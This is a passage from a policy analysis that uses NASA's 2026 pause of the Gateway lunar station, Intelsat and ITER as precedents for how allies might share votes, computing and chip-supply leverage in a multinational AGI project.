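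Six days later, on 24 March, Isaacman announced that NASA would pause Gateway and build a base on the Moon's surface. The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) describes the pause as indefinite, and most commentators have treated it as a cancellation. Calling it a pause may have had legal advantages. Terminating the memoranda would have required a year's notice, whereas a pause looks more like a change in participation, which requires only consultation. NASA may also have been reluctant to say it was cancelling a project Congress had just funded.

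NASA's budget situation was different from 2001, when the White House cut the space station because it was far over budget. Isaacman said NASA "doesn't have a top-line problem", meaning that its total budget was large enough, and that it was choosing where to concentrate its resources. The memoranda excuse a partner that cannot get funding, but NASA would have struggled to use that excuse in March 2026. It probably did not need to, because the list of modules was open to change. NASA would still need Congress's approval to move the money to other projects.

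An ally in an AGI project could face the same problem. Congress might approve several years of funding for a joint data centre, and the administration might then decide that a different system, without the ally's equipment, would meet the goal better.

### How much warning the partners had

NASA has a policy of "no surprises" towards its partners. Accounts differ on how well it followed that policy in March 2026.

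The Space Review's *After Gateway* (2026) claims that Europe, Japan and Canada learned of the decision at the same time as the public. But according to SpacePolicyOnline, NASA had already arranged a meeting with its partners that week to discuss the new plans. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, revealed the meeting on 19 March and said that he looked forward to it and had yet to see what NASA would propose.

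These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The partners knew from late February that NASA was rethinking Artemis, and they could read the public budget request. But five days before the announcement, the head of the largest partner agency did not know what it would contain, and NASA's latest public statement was that work on Gateway would continue. NASA may have told the partners privately a few hours or days before the public, but that would have given them little chance to influence the decision.

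The Atlantic Council is more cautious than The Space Review, reporting that the news "apparently" caught some partners off guard. The clearest evidence is that MDA Space, the company that was building Canada's robotic arm, called the change a surprise. The Space Review article argues for a lunar programme independent of the United States, so its author had a reason to describe NASA's conduct in the starkest terms.

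### NASA's case for a surface base

NASA had fairly strong reasons for the change. Astronauts can transfer directly from Orion to a lander, as NASA already planned for the first landing, and critics had long regarded Gateway as an unnecessary stop. The station was also late. Under the 2020 memoranda, the first parts were due in lunar orbit in 2023 and the first crew in 2024, but NASA had not launched any part of the station by the time of the pause.

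NASA plans to spend about $20 billion over seven years on a base near the Moon's south pole. It wants up to 30 robotic landings, starting in 2027, and eventually a crewed mission every six months. Competition with China is part of the motive. China has brought back two sets of lunar samples with robots since 2020, and NASA presents its new programme as a way to ensure that America never gives up the Moon again.

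The cancellations also affected American contractors. In June, NASA's inspector general found that contracts for now-cancelled Artemis hardware had reached $5.9 billion after large cost increases and delays (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). This supports NASA's view that the old plan was expensive and shows that NASA did not single out its foreign partners.

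But the partners would not necessarily get a better deal just because NASA had a better route to the Moon. NASA proposed using their existing Gateway commitments for the base, but did not immediately explain which ones it would use or what the partners would receive in return.

### What happened to the promised seats

Canada received half of what it was promised before it delivered the arm. Space Explored's *Canada and NASA strike agreement on Artemis Gateway* (2020) reported that the deal guaranteed two Canadian seats, including one on Artemis II. Jeremy Hansen took that seat in early April 2026, days after the pause, and became the first Canadian to fly around the Moon. NASA cannot take back that flight, but the second seat is less secure because Canada was providing an arm designed for Gateway in exchange for both.

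Europe's promised flights were vulnerable for a different reason, which was that all three were supposed to go to Gateway. European Spaceflight's *Italy Signs Agreement with NASA to Cooperate on Moon Base* reports that NASA had confirmed two of them for Gateway, while Aschbacher was pressing for the third to land on the Moon. After the pause, it was unclear whether Europe would keep any of the three.

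In June NASA chose Luca Parmitano, an Italian ESA astronaut, to pilot Artemis III. He is the first European on an Artemis crew, DW reported. The mission will now stay in Earth orbit, where the crew will practise docking Orion with two lunar landers, so Parmitano will not travel to the Moon. ESA still wants to send Europeans to the surface, according to Aviation Week's *ESA Seeks European Footprints On The Moon After Artemis III*. It is unclear whether NASA counts Parmitano's flight as one of the original three.

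Allies could reduce this risk by defining their reward as the benefit they want, rather than the machine that is supposed to provide it. A promise of "three flights to the Moon" would have survived the end of Gateway better than "three flights to Gateway". Likewise, an ally in an AGI project might ask for computing time on the project's best available model rather than a share of a named data centre, which could lose its value if the project moved elsewhere.

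Japan's two landings do not depend on Gateway. The pressurized rover suits the new plan better than the old one because astronauts at a surface base would have more use for it. Japan's equipment for Gateway has worse prospects because much of it was meant for I-Hab, the European module.

The Emirates' space centre promised to keep supporting NASA under the new plan, but it still had an airlock designed for a station that NASA no longer intended to build.

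### Italy's separate bargain

Aschbacher had promised on 19 March that NASA would see "a very united Europe" in Washington. Italy signed its own deal with NASA on 31 March, a week after the pause.

Italy had been leading the design of a habitat for the Moon's surface under a June 2022 agreement, so it already had something that NASA's new base needed. The March document was a statement of intent covering habitats, communications and scientific work. In return, Italy expected a seat for at least one astronaut. Its space agency said this would be in addition to any seats Italians received through ESA.

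The Italian Space Agency later raised the expected number of Italians on the Moon from one to two, according to We the Italians' *Two Italian astronauts expected to reach the Moon in expanded NASA partnership*. At a conference on 15 September, Isaacman said Italy was committing more than $5 billion to one of the first habitats, probably the first to reach the surface, and called the arrangement a "good deal" (Parsonson 2026, *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts*).

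Italy would be paying about $2.5 billion per astronaut if it received only the seats, but it is also supporting its own industry, because Thales Alenia Space is building the habitat in Italy. The $5 billion figure comes from Isaacman, the head of NASA, who had an interest in making it sound large. The deal he praised also began with a statement of intent, which normally creates no legal duty and is therefore a weaker document than the Gateway memoranda.

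Isaacman wants similar terms from others. Ruher (2026), in *Course à la Lune*, reports that NASA no longer wants to collect many flags for a press conference and instead wants "good deals" from its partners. Europe's planned cargo lander, Argonaut, may be left out as a result. This approach could benefit a country that can make a large, well-timed offer. ESA finds it harder to respond quickly because it needs its member states to agree, and one of them has already made a separate deal.

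NASA has preferred to negotiate with its partners one at a time, as it did with the space station memoranda. In an AGI project, the United States could accept a generous offer from one European country while the EU was still working out a common position. That country would get better terms, but its neighbours would lose some of their bargaining power.

### Europe's €260 million

In June, Aschbacher called for Europe to depend less on the United States in space, partly because of the end of Gateway and the cancellation of a joint mission to bring rock samples back from Mars. *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy* (Jones, 2026) quotes the choice facing Europe as "Do we pilot, or are we merely passengers?"

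ESA's governments will consider a first step in Rome on 15 December. *ESA to Redirect €260M From Existing Programmes to Fund New Exploration Projects* (Parsonson, 2026) reports that ESA will ask them to redirect €260 million from three exploration programmes in which American decisions have freed up money. The money would go towards European crew transport and new lunar projects. *The €260 Million Decision Facing Europe in Rome* (Kriening, 2026) suggests that launching astronauts could lead to a second launch pad in French Guiana for Ariane 6, one of Europe's rockets.

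This sum is small for such an ambitious goal. It is about a twentieth of what Isaacman said Italy would spend on its habitat, and it would cover only early work. Europe is staying in Artemis. According to ESA (2026), the plan combines more European autonomy with continued international cooperation, and the larger decisions will come at a ministerial meeting in 2028.

Still, the proposal lets Europe move unspent money to its own projects in 2026, an option it could hardly use after the space station cuts of 2001. This won't recover what Europe has already spent on Gateway, but it may make the next American offer easier to refuse.

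### Which contributions kept their value

What happened depended mostly on whether NASA still needed the hardware. Orion cannot fly without a European service module, so Europe kept an essential role in Artemis after Gateway stopped. By March 2026 it had delivered four of the six modules, and the other two were in production. Japan's rover and Italy's habitat were also useful for work on the lunar surface.

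A project can stop needing a part it once depended on. NASA wants to use commercially procured, reusable vehicles after Artemis V. ESA's head of exploration said in March that NASA was still planning to use the sixth service module, but nobody will need that module if Artemis V is Orion's last flight. An ally supplying chips or electricity to an AGI project should therefore consider how long the project will need them, as well as how much it needs them now.

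The value of reusable hardware is harder to judge. The Space Review article puts the partners' stranded investment at up to $3–4 billion and argues that I-Hab could become a surface habitat with minimal redesign. That seems optimistic, since engineers designed I-Hab for orbit. On the Moon it would have to survive a landing, stand in partial gravity and keep out abrasive dust. An ally's data centre would be easier to reuse, if the ally owned it and the chips inside.

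Political favour probably helped Italy, but its habitat also suited the new plan, it offered a lot of money, and it signed within a week. Any of these could have been enough to earn it a seat. The Emirates also offered support quickly, but they had been building an airlock for the cancelled station. Their experience suggests that goodwill does little to make up for not having something NASA wants.

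Timing also mattered. Canada's arm lost its intended purpose at least as completely as Europe's Gateway modules did, but Canada fared better because NASA provided part of the return for the arm, a flight for a Canadian astronaut, before the arm was due to start work. A partner that gets computing time or access to models while still building its contribution would be protected in the same way, but the lead state would then bear the risk that the partner never finished.

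### A lunar programme run by middle powers

The Space Review article proposes that the partners stop depending on NASA's plans and build their own lunar base. The founding members would be ESA, Japan, India, Canada, South Korea and Australia. They would sign a binding treaty and create an organisation with its own legal standing, so that no outside power could redirect the project on its own. Each member would have one vote, regardless of how much it paid.

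Countries with stranded Gateway hardware would receive credit for it towards their contributions. From 2027 to 2032 the group would set up equipment in lunar orbit. It would then build a permanent robotic base by 2038 and send astronauts after that. The article estimates the total cost up to the first crewed operations at $20–30 billion, which it says is a fifth to a third of the cost of comparable American or Chinese programmes.

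The agencies already work together in pairs. Japan and India, for example, are developing a lunar south pole rover that will carry European instruments. The proposal also appears compatible with the Artemis Accords, American-led principles for behaviour in space, because the accords are not binding and do not require countries to join any particular programme.

Paying members for stranded hardware would be harder than the article suggests. Europe would want credit for everything it had spent on I-Hab, while Australia, which has no stranded module, would want to give credit only for what the module saved the group. If adapting I-Hab cost nearly as much as building a new habitat, the fair credit might be close to zero. ITER's members avoided this argument by fixing the value of each part before anyone built it.

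The largest contributors would also be reluctant to accept equal votes. Europe has extra votes at ITER because it pays more, but under this proposal it would have the same vote as Australia. ESA's plan, in which Europe develops its own capabilities while continuing to cooperate, would require its member governments to give up less control.

The group would also need a way to get people to the Moon. The article lists rockets, robotic landers, life support and a robotic arm among what the members could contribute, but no spacecraft that could carry a crew. Unless the members developed one by 2038, they would have to buy seats from the United States or China, and those seats would again depend on another country's plans.

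## Proposals for an allied AGI project and who would hold the votes, 2023 to 2026

Researchers started publishing designs for a multinational AGI project in 2023. The early designs had detailed rules for security but almost none for voting. One later proposal would give allies only a right to be consulted. The most complete plan would give them votes, but those votes could give them very little influence.

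### CERN and a world monopoly

Proposed allied AGI projects are often called "CERN for AI". Members of CERN, the particle physics laboratory, share the cost of accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Each member has one vote on CERN's council, although the larger economies pay much more. The comparison is attractive because training the most advanced AI is also becoming too expensive for most countries.

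In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early, general case for international collaboration, arguing that it could help AI contribute to sustainable development and that coordinated regulation could remove obstacles to innovation.

A few months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made a much more drastic proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, under which one highly secure laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud companies block every other training run above a set size, initially 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The laboratory would first try to match the best models of 2023 with designs that it could prove safe, and would build stronger ones only if that worked.

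Hausenloy and colleagues expected the laboratory's first products to be scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments, which every member could have at almost no extra cost. They acknowledged that letting in many countries would make the laboratory harder to secure, so they proposed that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research.

The plan sets no voting rule and leaves political feasibility aside. The missing rule is a serious gap in a plan for a monopoly, because a country that had banned its own advanced AI would have no defined way to object to what the laboratory did.

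### A partnership with consultation but no votes

Belfield (2025) makes a narrower proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He describes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and Western companies. He argues that CERN, the space station and ITER are poor models because they are mainly scientific projects with little military value and can therefore include rivals.

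He prefers the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts allies into three tiers by how much they pay. A country's tier affects how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft.

Belfield considers several voting rules for an AGI partnership and thinks the United States would probably reject them all, because each risks deadlock or an American defeat. Washington would instead notify or consult its allies and then decide. They would still have "voice" and "exit", meaning they could complain or leave.

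Leaving the project might be expensive for an ally, because Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States, under American guard, and the ally would leave behind the chips it had helped to buy. Europe and Japan faced a similar problem with their space station laboratories in 2001. An ally might be better off under one of Belfield's options for access, which would send the model weights to licensed organisations in each member country. The ally would then have a copy at home, though inspectors would monitor how it was used.

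### How Intelsat counted votes

The United States has given allies formal votes over a technology it dominated. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as a model for AGI.

The United States did not need foreign money or technology to build the satellite network. Congress had created a private company, COMSAT, to set it up, and COMSAT ordered the first satellite before the other governments signed. But the Kennedy administration wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the contest for prestige, and it wanted a system that reached poor countries. AT&T, which controlled almost all international calls from the United States, had little commercial reason to serve those countries. The network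 also needed ground stations abroad, which other countries had to build or let Americans build.

Members of Intelsat invested capital, earned a return on it and paid separately for the service they used. They had free access to the organisation's inventions and technical data. Their companies got contracts in proportion to national investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

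Votes depended on each country's expected use of the network, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico increased the American share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. New members reduced the existing members' shares, but together they could hold no more than 17%, and the agreement guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%.

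COMSAT had a permanent majority, so it could carry any ordinary vote for the United States. The allies' influence came from a list of fourteen important decisions that required the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree.

The Europeans could only delay some of these decisions. If members had not agreed after 60 days on the budget, contracts, launches or satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra points, and the United States could go ahead with just Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous, but as on the space station, the allies may only have agreed because they knew they would lose a vote.

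In return for such favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position. The talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much Americans used the network, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also gave members a procedure for establishing separate regional systems, which the 1964 terms had ruled out.

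A new assembly gave each country one vote. Important board decisions now needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three governors. The United States could no longer pass anything alone, and it could not block a decision that nearly every other governor wanted.

The allies gained from the second negotiation because their bargaining position had improved over time. That might not happen with AGI. Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead is growing. An ally that had closed its own AI programme to join would also have less to bargain with in a second negotiation.

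### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the satellite model into a detailed plan, with a draft treaty. This tentative research note describes its specifics as almost certainly wrong and offers them to give critics something definite to work on.

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included because they are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important to chipmaking, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

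The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve another 10% for countries that follow the rules, dividing half equally and half by population. It would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Countries' votes would depend on their equity, while companies and individuals would receive profits but no votes.

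A country would need more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board. The eight smaller founders would together hold 15%, an average of just under 2% each, but if they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well short of a seat. Members could contribute goods and services as well as money, but the draft has no method for valuing them. A country that supplied chips or engineers would therefore have to negotiate how many votes they were worth.

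A simple majority would settle most questions. The draft treaty reserves a higher threshold for "major decisions", which include:

- which company develops the AI
- limits on the values the developers give it, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model and when to release its weights
- whether private companies receive the project's intellectual property
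- whom to exclude from membership, and which outside countries are in good standing
- how to enforce the treaty and whether to amend it

Members would stop training rival frontier models. Anyone who wanted to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the 2023 consortium's limit, would need the organisation's approval and would have to accept oversight to check that the model could not automate much of AI research. In another note in the series, Forethought argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting.

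Countries outside the project that accepted the ban would get cheap but restricted access to models, some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude those that refused from trade in AI.

The plan spreads out physical control to prevent the United States from taking over the project after it builds AGI. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed (six if there were nine founders).

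Encryption would protect stored weights better than a model in use, because a data centre needs usable weights to run the model. Once six founders had agreed to run it in Texas, American officials might be able to copy it there. The kill switches would partly address this, but if one government could use them alone, it could threaten to stop everyone else's work. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and disable only those.

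### What 52% of the equity could decide

With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide anything that needed only a simple majority. That would probably include the budget and the size of the next training run, because neither is on the draft treaty's list of decisions that need more. At Intelsat, by contrast, the budget required allied votes. The other countries could not pass anything without the United States, since together they would have at most 48%.

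Deploying a new model is a major decision. If all the equity carries votes, the United States would need 66.7% to approve a deployment, which is 14.7 points more than it holds. The other eight founders' 15 points would be just enough if all of them agreed. But the United States would not need any of them if other countries had bought the 23% on sale and supported the deployment. The eight could not block it by themselves, because blocking would take more than a third of the votes.

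The allies' position gets worse if some of the equity carries no votes. Companies' shares carry none, and the plan doesn't make clear whether the reserved 10% carries any. The table shows how much support, measured in equity, the United States would need from voting partners to reach two-thirds, or a stricter threshold of three-quarters.

| Equity that carries votes | American share of votes | Extra equity needed for two-thirds | Extra equity needed for three-quarters |
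|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 14.7 points | 23.0 points |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 8.0 points | 15.5 points |
| All except 23% sold to companies | 67.5% | None | 5.8 points |
| The founders' 67% only | 77.6% | None | None |

The United States has two-thirds of the votes once investors without votes own 22% of the equity. This could happen if companies bought most of the shares on sale. The United States could also start with two-thirds of the votes if only the founders could vote in the project's early years.

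Forethought's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits that requirement. With it, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, however little equity they held, and any four founders could block a deployment. The requirement would matter far more to the smaller founders than a few extra percentage points of equity.

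Intelsat's 1964 voting rule would also help. It required a fixed number of votes beyond those of the United States, so a larger American share did not reduce the support needed from allies.

Even four determined founders would have only a veto. They could hold back a new model, but they could not outvote the United States to halt a training run or withdraw a model already in use. They would have to rely on the kill switches to do either.

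### One dispute under three designs

The space station, Intelsat and ITER offer different precedents for an ally's rights. Suppose Japan has a tenth of a joint AGI project. The United States wants to give a new model to its armed forces immediately, but Japan wants three more months of safety tests.

| Design | What Japan can rely on | What it takes to approve the model |
|---|---|---|
| Space station | A fixed tenth of the computing time | The American chair, if the issue is technical |
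| Intelsat | A tenth of the votes | American votes plus enough others |
| ITER | Equal licences and a veto on major matters | Every member's agreement |

If the project followed the space station's rules, Japan would keep its computing time whatever happened. It could argue that military use was a political issue, which the chair has no power to decide. But this argument would not stop the Americans from running the model in their own data centres, just as the Pentagon can use the station's American modules. Japan could only keep the military out of data centres that it owned.

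Under Intelsat-style voting with a two-thirds threshold, Japan would have a tenth of the votes and could block the model only with partners holding more than 23%. If decisions had to be unanimous, Japan could block the model alone, but so could any other member, including one that had no objection to the model but wanted a concession on something else. ITER's members can accept that risk partly because delays to a fusion experiment rarely endanger anyone. Members of an AGI project with a rival close behind might find it intolerable.

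An agreement could combine these rights. Japan, for example, could have a fixed share of computing time and a vote on a short list of major decisions, while an American chair decided everything else. Forethought's plan includes the vote and the American chair but doesn't guarantee members any computing time. They would get profits, influence and permission to buy advanced chips.

### When use without a vote is enough

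For many purposes an ally may not need a vote. A health ministry that uses AI to read scans needs a reliable service at a known price, just as a hospital needs electricity but not a seat on the power company's board. Votes also take time and political effort, and a country with 2% of them will rarely change a result. The United States would probably find it easier to grant computing time than control, so an ally that insisted on votes might get less computing time and less control.

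This argument works best when a bad decision mainly affects the user, who can stop using the tool. It works less well for decisions about safety, deployment and military use. If the project released a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, Japan would be in danger whether or not it had received its hours, and it could not avoid the risk by giving up its share.

A country's use of AI may also be insecure unless it has some control over the systems. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that a country with leading AI could cut off other countries, give them a worse service or keep its best systems for itself. It could also copy sensitive data that they send to its models. Abecassis and colleagues add that private firms can change suppliers, but citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that depends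 on foreign AI.

A small vote would be weak protection against any of this. A country with 2% of the votes and no chips might be worse off than one with no votes and a working copy of the model in its own data centre. The case for decision rights is strongest for a few choices that affect everyone and are hard to reverse, such as releasing the weights. Forethought's list of major decisions covers most of these but does not name military use. Military use would presumably count as deployment, although the United States could argue that internal government use does not.

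### Objections on security, speed and feasibility

Each government that joins the project gives spies another way in. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who passed secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union, but notes that several of the other spies were American. He responds that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that American agencies could guard the project on American soil. Forethought would give full technical access only to a small founding group.

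Keeping all the chips and every copy of the weights in the United States would make theft harder but leave the allies with very little recourse. Forethought's plan to spread data centres across nine countries would give the allies more protection and create more sites to defend.

Shared control could also slow the project down. Forethought accepts that bureaucracy might let competitors catch up, or lead to mistakes that cause humans to lose control of AI, so it leaves daily decisions to the United States. It also hopes that combining resources would give the project a large enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments, which a company in a close race could not do without falling behind.

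Intelsat was quick by the standards of international organisations. Its members signed the first agreements two years after Congress created COMSAT, launched a satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. But the early launch is weak evidence of how fast the members could decide together, because COMSAT had ordered the satellite before they signed. An AGI project would start behind private companies. Belfield expects them to have already ordered the current generation of chips, so the project would have to wait for the next one.

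The hardest objection to answer is that an allied project may not be feasible. Belfield ranks an allied project above private and national ones for safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility. Governments developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies own today's leading AI. Belfield thinks nationalising these companies would cost trillions of dollars or end up in court, so he would let them share the profits. Forethought would hire one or more of them as contractors and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise manage.

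Washington would still need a reason to share control. Forethought points to allied money, talent and chipmaking, and suggests that the allies form a coalition before they approach the United States, as European countries did in the Intelsat talks. Forethought thinks the project would be most likely if American leaders expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, but it thinks they are more likely to believe that AI will matter about as much as electricity.

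Countries outside the alliance have a different complaint. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums will serve their members and leave everyone else to manage the consequences. Forethought concedes much of this, calling the founding group it proposes unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but doubts that the United States would accept a broader one.

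### Proposals with and without American leadership

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership without the United States. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent and computing resources but cannot keep up with the leaders on their own. They expect a leading training run in 2028 to cost about $6.6 billion and the computers for it to cost about $20.6 billion. Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff and receive licences in proportion to their contributions, but the proposal does not set out voting shares.

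The United States would have no veto over this partnership but could still put pressure on it, because the partnership would need advanced chips, many of them sold by American companies. Leicht complains in *The Moonshot* that no advocate of such a project has worked out how to protect it simultaneously from American coercion and a backlash from voters at home.

OpenAI favours American leadership of international AI governance. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, a vice president at the company, said in May 2026 that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and oversee the laboratories. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the forum would make the technology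 available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

Altman's offer is easier to accept than a joint project because a country would not have to pay for data centres or close its own programme. But access that depends on good behaviour is less secure than a share the country has paid for, particularly if the United States has the most say in what counts as good behaviour. Another idea is to let foreign governments and citizens buy shares in an AGI company.

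Forethought has also proposed a way to postpone the bargaining until AGI is close. Once AI passed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure whether the details or the enforcement would work. A month would also be very little time, since the space station's partners needed more than two years to negotiate their first treaty, when less was at stake.

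## Chips, energy and talent as allied contributions

Forethought's plan includes the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea because of their roles in the chip industry. Each supplies a chokepoint input, meaning one that is necessary, available from very few suppliers and slow to replace. Russia's position on the International Space Station was strongest when it supplied things the station continually used up. By that standard, South Korea's memory chips may give it more immediate leverage than the Netherlands gets from its chipmaking machines, which receive most of the attention.

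### Who makes the parts of an AI chip

The American company Nvidia supplies about 86% of specialised AI chips, but companies elsewhere do most of the manufacturing. A factory in Taiwan uses Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals to print the design on a silicon wafer, then joins the finished chip to memory that usually comes from South Korea. Most of the market shares given here come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints.

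The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits with light. It is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which manufacturers need for the most advanced chips. Sim, Smith and Kakkad write in *Technological Chokepoints* (2026) that each EUV machine costs at least $220 million. They think a second supplier would take years to appear, because it would have to recreate skills that ASML and its partners built over decades. The mirrors come only from the German company Zeiss, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser that helps produce the light.

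An EUV machine is delivered once but needs expert servicing for as long as it runs. In the second quarter of 2026, ASML earned €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion in sales from servicing and upgrading customers' existing machines (ASML, 2026). If ASML stopped selling new machines, existing factories would stop expanding but keep making chips. If it also stopped servicing installed machines, chip output would gradually fall.

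Taiwan had 92% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication in 2021, the latest year the study gives. The Taiwanese company TSMC also does roughly 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. TSMC's Arizona factory gives an idea of how long it takes to build capacity elsewhere. The company announced the factory in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, more than four years later, even though it already knew the process.

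High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about four-fifths of the market, and the American company Micron has most of the rest. Every new AI chip needs new memory, so a halt in Korean deliveries would hold up chip production as soon as stocks ran out. Micron could expand, but a new memory factory takes years to build.

Japan's strength is in materials. Making chips can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The lack of a single chemical can stop a factory. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of silicon wafers. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu are among the main makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. Photoresist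 degrades in storage, so a factory cannot keep many years' supply.

In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking chemicals to that country. South Korean companies looked for other sources, their government subsidised domestic suppliers, and the factories kept running. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023. This was a mild test of export restrictions because Japan continued to license some shipments, but it gave a major customer a reason to buy less from Japan.

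### Power and sites

No ally has a near-monopoly on electricity. Forethought observes that power is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries, and that the United States could expand supply more easily than many of them. But an ally can offer a site where a large amount of power is available soon, while American projects wait for grid connections and permits.

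The United Arab Emirates has made the largest offer of this kind. In May 2025 it announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with room for 5 gigawatts of data centres, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. But building in the Gulf carries a physical risk. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for several weeks during the 2026 war with Iran, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The Nordic countries are safer and have plenty of hydropower, but their projects are smaller. A site near Narvik in Norway, announced in July 2025, was planned to start with 230 megawatts.

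Canada already sells hydropower and nuclear power to American states, and in March 2025 Ontario tried to use these sales as leverage. In response to American tariffs, it put a 25% surcharge on electricity going to Michigan, Minnesota and New York. The next day President Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium to 50%. Ontario suspended the surcharge that afternoon, and Trump dropped the increase. Electricity is as continuous a contribution as a partner can make, but it gave Ontario little leverage because the United States could do more damage in return.

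A country that hosts a data centre has more leverage than a surcharge would give it, because the chips are on its territory. It could cut the power or, in an extreme case, seize the building. The United States can anticipate this and keep its most important computing at home, which is one reason offers of cheap power may earn an ally less than it hopes.

### Researchers

A government can contribute researchers only in a loose sense, because it does not own them. It can pay their salaries, second those who already work for it, or stop discouraging them from leaving. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. A democracy would struggle to enforce such a ban on people who already live in California, and some of them would become American citizens.

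The United States relies heavily on foreign-born talent, but much of it does not come from allies. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, about three-quarters had earned their first degrees in the United States or China. The remaining quarter had earned theirs in other countries, allied or not.

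Washington also controls who can enter the United States, and it has not always acted as if it needed more researchers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which many technology companies use to hire foreign staff. The better argument for talent as leverage comes from Forethought, which thinks researchers from other countries might become nervous about helping to build AGI if the United States would end up wholly dominant, and that an allied project would reassure them. Their willingness to help could matter a great deal for a few years, but much less once AI systems did most of the research.

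### How the inputs compare

The replacement times in the table are rough estimates for a well-funded American effort that starts from today's industry.

| Input | Who holds it | Share of supply | Time to replace | Flow or one-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, with German suppliers | 100% | Probably a decade or more | One-off machines, continuing service |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Mainly TSMC | 92% in Taiwan (2021) | Four years or more | Continuing |
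| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | About 80% | Two to four years | Continuing |
| Wafers and photoresist | Mainly Japanese companies | Five firms make 90% of wafers | One to three years | Continuing |
| Power and sites | State utilities and private developers | No dominant ally | One to five years | Continuing |
| Researchers | The researchers themselves | No dominant ally | Years to train, less to recruit elsewhere | Continuing |

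Companies hold all the chip inputs. Their links to governments are fairly weak, although a Taiwanese state fund owns about 6% of TSMC and a fund backed by the Japanese government bought JSR in 2024.

### Why a monopoly is not yet a bargaining chip

The United States already gets these inputs by paying for them. If the Dutch government wanted to contribute 40 EUV machines to an AGI project, it would have to buy them from ASML for at least $8.8 billion, so its contribution would be money. It could instead promise to allow the exports, but it already allows them. To earn anything in return, an ally has to offer something that the market does not already provide.

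Forethought's list of reasons for the United States to share control includes what allies could offer on chips. They could guarantee the project first place in the queue for advanced chips when supply is short, persuade ASML and TSMC to expand faster, or promise not to sell the best chips to anyone else. These promises would be worth most in a shortage, but they would require governments to direct private companies in ways that most governments have avoided. Sim and colleagues warn that this could discourage people from founding or expanding companies in those countries.

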